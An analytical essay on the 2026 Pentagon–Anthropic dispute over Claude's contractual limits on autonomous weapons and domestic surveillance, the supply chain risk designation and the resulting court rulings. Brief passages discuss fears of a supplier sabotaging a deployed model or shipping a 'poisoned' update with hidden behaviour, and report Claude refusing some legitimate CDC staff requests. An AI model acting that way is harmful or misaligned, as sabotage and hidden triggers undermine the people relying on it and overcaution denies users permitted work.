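Robert Work, Kathleen Hicks and the officials who wrote Directive 3000.09 set limits on autonomous weapons from inside the Pentagon. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also set a limit, in its terms for military use of the model. In early 2026 the Pentagon rejected that limit and tried to shut the company out of defense work. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding the matter, but hardly contested Anthropic's view that current models were too unreliable to choose targets by themselves.

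### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. He described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins", mainly meaning the speed of adopting technology. He told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly projects put software into use, and to get the newest commercial models to the troops within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", accepting that some AI systems would not fully do what people intend.

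Hegseth wanted to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, although the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review. Hegseth may not have had the directive in mind. He did not mention it or human approval of force, even though one of his seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

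The order that mattered most to Anthropic gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It came near the end, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wanted models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also ordered program managers to design AI systems whose components could be replaced quickly. That is sensible engineering, but it also makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

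### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits that followed. While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

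Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that safeguards inside the models also enforced the two limits, but the court found that the limit on military use was "purely contractual". If an officer had used Claude to pick targets for a drone that attacked without approval, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a news report, if at all.

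The limit was also narrower than the dispute might suggest. Claude was the language model inside Maven when commanders struck about 13,000 targets in Iran. Anthropic's terms do not seem to have ruled this out, because a person approved the strikes. For the same reason, the limit would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. It would have applied if the software had sent its chosen targets straight to a weapon.

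### From talks to a blacklist

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for all military personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

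Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential.

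The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. Claude was still in use when the war with Iran began a day later.

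Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Between those dates, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His message is hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons for now, but not to such weapons in principle. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines them as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate "selecting and engaging targets", and says they "may prove critical for our national defense". Amodei wrote that current models were not reliable enough and that the guardrails such weapons need did not exist yet. He said that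 Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

His objection to mass domestic surveillance was more fundamental, because he considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine these records into a picture of any person's life. A contract for "any lawful use" would have allowed this.

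The reliability argument is plausible. A model that was wrong about one target in 100 would have picked 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 in Iran. But people make mistakes too, and Frank Kendall's standard was whether a machine decides better than a person at their best. Amodei's statement gives no error rate for Claude or for people. It also sets no test that a future model would have to pass, which makes a temporary limit harder to accept because neither side knows what would end it.

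Anthropic also gave the Pentagon some reason to suspect that the limit was permanent. It argued that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. In an essay that January, Amodei had discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons and called for "bright red lines." A reader of only those passages could reasonably have expected Anthropic to judge every future model unready.

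### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued that the president and the officials he appoints decide, within the law, how the military fights, and that a supplier has no say. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought that if a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses, it creates uncertainty in operations.

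This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If the makers of a drone's engine, radio and explosive each prohibited some lawful use, a commander would also have to check several contracts before an attack. Manufacturers tell customers what their products cannot safely do, but an aircraft maker that specifies a maximum speed does not usually forbid an air force to exceed it in an emergency. Amodei's point about reliability was a warning of this kind, but his contract term went further and prohibited the use.

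The Pentagon also argued that the prohibition was unnecessary. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and its commanders promised that people would always make the final decisions. But the word "lawful" did not guarantee this, because no statute required a person to approve each attack and Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons after a senior review. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely on a rule the Pentagon could change on its own, and in June Trump ordered it to rewrite that rule.

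Michael gave further reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

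The example of a ship with 14 seconds to stop a missile is a better argument against vague contract terms than for removing the limit. The ship would have no time to call a software company, but its defenses fire under rules that officers have written in advance, and a language model has no obvious job then. The two sides could also have written exceptions into the contract beforehand.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. Even so, a commander in wartime would not want to wonder whether a supplier was about to object.

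### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on national security systems | Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain law |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
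| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether there was a risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond first.

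The worry about updates is reasonable, since testers could miss a behavior that someone had hidden in a model. But it applies to every supplier, and Hegseth's memo made it worse by requiring that troops have each new model within 30 days of its release, which leaves testers very little time to find problems.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. At the hearing in May, he had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.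 The majority's worry about unpredictability is close to Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If language models are this unpredictable, the military should be cautious about letting any company's model choose whom to kill.

Neither case was about whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would remove the label but not force the Pentagon to accept the limit. The September ruling could still affect limits at other companies, because a company that wants to restrict how the military uses its product now risks losing much more than one contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warned that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

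On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

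The break was never complete. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safety layer would work. Google's Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since the platform launched in December 2025 (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon also planned to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano.

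If officials followed Hegseth's memo, new AI contracts signed since July allow any lawful use. A supplier could then limit the military only by building refusals into the model, which the memo also discourages. In one respect, refusals would be worse for the Pentagon than the contractual limits Anthropic had asked for, because a refusal during a battle could get people killed, whereas a contractual limit cannot make the software fail. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

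Hegseth's claim that other suppliers had never raised such concerns may have been true of their executives, but not of all their employees. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits that February, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Autonomy or authority

The dispute was partly about what limits to place on autonomous weapons, but mostly about who sets them. Hegseth found Anthropic's concerns understandable, the Pentagon said it had no plan to use Claude for autonomous weapons, and Amodei accepted that the country might need such weapons one day. If they all meant what they said, they agreed about what Claude should do in 2026 and would disagree only when the Pentagon judged a model ready to choose targets and Anthropic did not. The Pentagon may have expected that to happen soon. It was already developing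 AI agents for the kill chain, and seven months later it announced a command for autonomous warfare.

Speed played a smaller part in the dispute than Hegseth's January memo suggests. His reasoning resembles the speed argument for full autonomy, but it is about who adopts AI first. Michael likewise said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). A military can install a new model every month and still require a person to approve each attack, so winning the race to adopt AI does not require fully autonomous weapons.

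Michael's complaint about the phone call concerned reaction time, but he objected to waiting for a company's approval, not an officer's. The volume and lost-link arguments would have supported autonomy more directly, but Hegseth used neither in the memo or in his post announcing the ban. He and Trump both wrote that day about who commands the military, and neither claimed that people made decisions too slowly.

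### The comparison with 2015

Anthropic's limit was similar in substance to Work's. By 2017 Work was treating his limit as open to review, and Amodei also tied his to the state of the technology. Amodei's may have been stricter, because his definition of a fully autonomous weapon could easily cover the ship-hunting machine in Work's Saipan example.

In 2015 the Pentagon's deputy secretary presented human control as a reason the United States would win. In 2026 his successors treated a similar limit as a threat to national security when a supplier imposed it. This contrast does not establish that the Pentagon had changed its mind about autonomous weapons, because the two limits applied to different people in different ways.

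Robert Work's speeches on limiting autonomy were not binding. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter could have overruled him, and Work never had to choose between his limit and a military advantage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons binds everyone below the Secretary until a Secretary changes it. A contract binds both sides until it ends, and neither can change it alone, so Anthropic's contract term was the only one of these three limits that an outsider could have tried to enforce against the Pentagon. Work never offered to give a company that power, and he might well have refused to, as the Pentagon did.

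Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 is a closer precedent, since another company took over its work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a similar handover, but the government instead gave Anthropic a label that, by his account, it had never before applied to an American company. This suggests that the Pentagon's treatment of suppliers changed more than its policy on autonomy. An important difference is that Google was leaving a young project, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay, on its own terms, in a system the military was about to use in a war.
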